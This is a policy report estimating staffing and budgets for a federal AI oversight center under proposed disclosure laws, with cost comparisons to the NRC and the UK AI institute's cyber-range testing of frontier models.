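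New York divides all the direct and indirect costs of administering the law among the large developers, and the legislature set no budget for the work. If DIGIT cost $6.5 million a year, the middle estimate below for substantive review, and six companies shared it equally, each would pay about $1.1 million.

New York will still spend more on oversight than DIGIT's own costs show, because the state has split up the work. Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the law on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week earlier, Hochul had launched a research initiative that will test frontier models independently, PYMNTS's *New York Launches AI Safety Center Ahead of RAISE Act Deadline* (2026) reported. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported $55 million for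 a new AI research center at the state university in Binghamton. That center may be the same project PYMNTS described, and the money may cover buildings or several years of work.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, is an example of a full safety regulator. In the mid-2020s it had about 2,800 employees and a budget a little under $1 billion. Congress requires it to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. It charges license holders a yearly fee and bills companies for the time its staff spend on reviews and inspections, at a standard rate of a little over $300 an hour.

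The NRC's total budget is a poor guide to the cost of overseeing AI developers. The agency oversees more than 90 power reactors and thousands of other users of radioactive material, and it stations inspectors at the plants. A reactor can run for decades on a design the agency reviewed once, whereas an AI developer may replace a model after two months. Dividing the NRC's budget by the number of power reactors gives about $10 million each, or $60 million for six AI developers, but that total sounds plausible only by coincidence. The hourly rate is more useful because it is the price of one federal technical specialist's time.

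### What the work costs per person

Excluding outside contracts and computing lowers the Institute for Progress's figure of $454,000 per employee to about $385,000, or about $241 an hour at 1,600 productive hours a year.

The estimate includes one manager, lawyer or administrator for every four specialists, a higher ratio than the Institute for Progress uses, because the office would also handle legal filings. That raises the cost to about $301 an hour, close to the NRC's rate, which also covers supervisors and support staff. The cost per person therefore seems about right, though the two agencies may count hours differently.

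The number of people needed is less certain. The workload estimate gave the hours required if work arrived evenly and no job was ever vacant, so the budget estimate adds 25 percent more specialists to cover busy periods, vacancies and training. It also includes at least five specialists for substantive review, even in the low case, where the hours alone would require fewer than four, because no one is an expert in all of cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, machine learning and safeguards.

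| Item | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per employee | $385,000 | $385,000 | $385,000 | Institute for Progress |
| Contractors | 10% of staff costs | 10% | 10% | Institute for Progress |
| Extra specialists for peaks and vacancies | 25% | 25% | 25% | Assumption |
| Managers, lawyers and administrators | 1 per 4 specialists | 1 per 4 | 1 per 4 | Assumption |
| People to run the filing system | 2 | 3 | 4 | Assumption |
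| Secure system for confidential filings | $0.5 million | $1 million | $2 million | Assumption |
| Secure rooms and computers for testing | $1 million | $2 million | $5 million | Assumption |
| New test environments, at $1 million each | 2 | 4 | 8 | Inferred from the UK institute's work |
| Model usage per release | $25,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 | Calculated from the UK institute's test runs |

### Whether people or computing drive the cost

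The last two rows come from a test that the UK institute published on 1 December 2026. The test measured whether AI models could break into a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, without human help. The institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a network that follows a reviewed security design and has no attack route planted by its builders. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

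OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Both models cost $10 to $11 an hour to run, less than a twentieth of the cost of a specialist's time.

If every run cost the median, the 23 successful runs would have cost about $6,700. If four people worked on the network for the five months, their time alone would have cost about $640,000 at the center's cost per employee, roughly a hundred times as much. With SpecterOps and equipment, a total of about $1 million seems reasonable, and the estimate uses that for each new test environment. The institute did not say how many people worked on the network, so the real figure could easily be half or double.

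Simpler tests cost even less to run. GPT-5.5 solved one difficult problem, decoding a compiled program, in 10 minutes and 22 seconds for $1.73, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic's Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The UK institute uses 95 such challenges. At that price, ten attempts at each would cost about $1,600.

So people account for most of the cost, and they spend most of their time building the test. Once the institute had built Zero Energy, it needed only four days, from 10 to 13 November, to test GPT-6.2 Astra on it. The second model is therefore much cheaper to test than the first, as long as the test still distinguishes one model from another. An office that wants informative tests has to keep paying for new ones, and Zero Energy may already be too easy. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range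 to hold for a lot longer." AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the first model to complete the institute's earlier, weakly defended network, Claude Mythos Preview, did so only in April.

Computing could still become a large part of the cost. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported the institute's July warning that cheap tests may understate what a model can do and that the most informative ones may be expensive. This is because one success shows that a model can do something, while a failure may only mean that the budget was too small. After GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network for $50, nobody needed to spend more to show that it could. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but it might have succeeded with a bigger budget. Developers usually claim in their safety reports that a model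 *cannot* do something dangerous, so verifying those claims requires the more expensive tests.

The middle assumption of $100,000 per release would pay for 50 tests as costly as Zero Energy, with 12 runs each at $168 per run. The low assumption would pay for about 12 such tests, and the high assumption would pay for 50 tests with 12 runs each at $429 per run. In the middle case, model usage would cost as much as staff only at about $500,000 per release, five times the assumed amount. Developers might give the center free usage under their agreements, but it would have to pay for its own hardware to run downloadable models at full strength.

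### The estimate

Each level's budget includes the cost of the previous level but excludes the cost of the center's current work. Budgets are in millions of dollars a year.

| Level of oversight | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing check: staff | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Filing check: budget** | **1.3** | **2.3** | **3.7** |
| Substantive review: staff | 9 | 13 | 26 |
| **Substantive review: budget** | **4.3** | **6.5** | **13.0** |
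| Verification by testing: staff | 19 | 47 | 93 |
| **Verification by testing: budget** | **11.8** | **30.5** | **72.4** |

A filing check takes almost no specialist time, so most of its cost goes to running the office. Staff have to watch for incident reports, cover for colleagues on leave and protect documents that foreign intelligence services would want.

In the middle case for testing, staff would cost $18.1 million, new test environments $4.0 million, model usage $3.6 million, secure rooms and computers $2.0 million, contractors $1.8 million and the filing system $1.0 million, or about $870,000 in total for each of the 35 specialists. The UK institute's budget is at most about $800,000 per technical employee and also covers grants and general research, so the estimate per person is not obviously too low. If the total is too low, it is more likely because the estimate includes too few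 people. The UK institute has about three times as many technical staff and has tested a third as many models a year as the middle case requires.

### What four budgets would buy

The table compares the estimate with the center's present budget, the $20 million in H.R. 9363, the administration's request for $28 million and Obernolte's $100 million. The table sets aside $10 million for the center's current work, including tests of Chinese models and guidelines for developers.

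| Yearly budget | If the center kept its current work | If it dropped everything else |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | No new oversight | Substantive review in the low and middle cases |
| $20 million | Substantive review in the low and middle cases | Testing in the low case |
| $28 million | Substantive review in every case, or testing in the low case | Testing in the low case, and nearly in the middle case |
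| $100 million | Testing in every case, with about $18 million left | The same, with about $28 million left |

With a $10 million budget, the center could add filing checks by cutting something else, probably without much harm. Substantive review in the middle case would take almost two-thirds of that budget, so the center would be reading what developers wrote about their models and doing much less testing of its own.

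With $20 million, the center could judge documents properly in most circumstances, and perhaps test a few models to check those documents. It would be about $2 million short of the low estimate for testing. The gap may be smaller because the estimate counts twice the testing of some American models that the center already does under its agreements. In the first year, though, writing the FRONTIER Act's rules would take another six person-years, or about $2.3 million.

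The $28 million looks sufficient for reviewing developers' filings, but Gates and Szakal do not list that work among the tasks it would fund, and the request reached Congress before either disclosure bill existed. If lawmakers required the reviews without increasing the funding, the center would have to choose between reviewing filings and the testing that the money was meant to expand.

Only the $100 million budget would cover testing in the high case. The remaining $18 million would pay for about 39 more people at the Institute for Progress's full rate, who could work on the June draft's many other duties. The $100 million would also cover an office the size of the British institute plus substantive review in the high case, which together would total about $93 million. Obernolte's figure is therefore too large for the middle case but reasonable if he wants a center that can keep up in a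 bad year.

### What changes the answer most

The following figures change one assumption at a time. Each starts from the middle case for testing, at $30.5 million a year.

| Change | New budget (millions) |
|---|---|
| 12 releases a year instead of 36 | $17.4 |
| 72 releases a year | $50.2 |
| Each test takes 480 hours instead of 960 | $23.4 |
| Each test takes 1,920 hours | $44.8 |
| 12 companies instead of 6, with the same 36 releases | $32.9 |
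| 12 companies, with six releases each | $52.6 |
| Document reviews take half as long | $28.4 |
| Document reviews take twice as long | $34.7 |
| Model usage costs $1 million per release | $62.9 |
| Licensed auditors do most of the testing | $18.6 |

The number of companies affects the budget much less than people imply in the political argument about a "handful" of them. Six more companies would add only $2.4 million if the total number of releases stayed the same, because reading a framework or an audit takes a week or two. They would add about $22 million if each released a new model every two months. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a "substantial modification" could therefore affect the center's budget more than its revenue thresholds do.

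Officials will write that definition, so they will partly control their own workload. A loose rule could exempt most updates and bring the cost close to the $17.4 million for 12 releases, but it would be risky because a small update can greatly change what a model can do. Another way to save money would be to require a report for each significant change but a full round of tests only when a short first check found something new.

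Testing depth is harder for officials to control, because it depends on how fast models improve. In the middle case, increasing testing from 960 hours to 1,920 would cost $14.3 million more a year, over twice the total cost of substantive review.

AI tools could reduce the hours for some tasks more than others. A model can already check whether a filing is missing a section, and could probably list what a developer changed in its framework since last year. But reading documents takes only 6.3 of the 27.9 person-years in the middle case, so halving that time would save about $2 million. Halving the time for tests would save $7 million, and doing both would reduce the budget to about $21 million.

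The larger savings would come from using AI to build test environments and run tests. There is some reason to expect this. Constantin reports that the models in the Zero Energy runs formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. A model that can do this can probably also help build a network to attack. But the same progress makes old tests useless sooner. The center would also rely on models from the companies it was checking, or on weaker ones it could run itself, so a person would have to confirm any result that might lead to a penalty. A budget written now would be safer if it assumed that the time saved goes into harder tests.

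Higher pay could also raise the budget. If Congress let the center pay everyone $290,000, the middle case would cost about $35 million with overhead unchanged, or about $39 million if overhead rose in proportion to pay.

### Whether it is too early to estimate

Roll Call reported that Obernolte thinks nobody can yet know the right budget or number of technical experts, and there is a good case for his view. Officials have not written the rules that would decide which releases count. The center has never published how long its tests take or how many people work on them. This report's estimate assumes values for both, and its high figure for testing is six times its low one. The UK institute expected one of its tests to last much longer than it did, so a forecast of testing costs in 2029 deserves little confidence.

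The cost is less uncertain at the lower levels of oversight. Substantive review would cost $13 million even in the high case, and under every set of assumptions $10 million would be too little to cover both that review and the center's present work. Congress could set that part of the budget now. Nobody can estimate the cost of testing precisely yet, but within a year the center could count releases and measure how long each test takes. It could publish the hours and computing each evaluation used without revealing the results.

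Congress also does not have to choose the final figure at the start, because the center cannot hire fast enough to spend it. Even if the center doubled in size each year, it could use only about $20 million in the first year and $39 million in the second. Those amounts are close to the combined cost of its present work and testing, which would be $21.8 million in the low case and $40.5 million in the middle case. The difference between the middle and high cases would not affect what the center could spend until the third year, when there would be real data on releases and hours.

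Overestimating the budget would also do less harm at this stage than underestimating it. Under a $100 million authorization, appropriators could give the center $20 million and raise the amount as it grew. Under a $20 million authorization, any larger sum could face a procedural objection in the House. Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment, which left the bill at $20 million, also an estimate. That amount would pay for the center's present work and a careful reading of developers' documents in the middle case, but not for routinely testing whether the documents are true.
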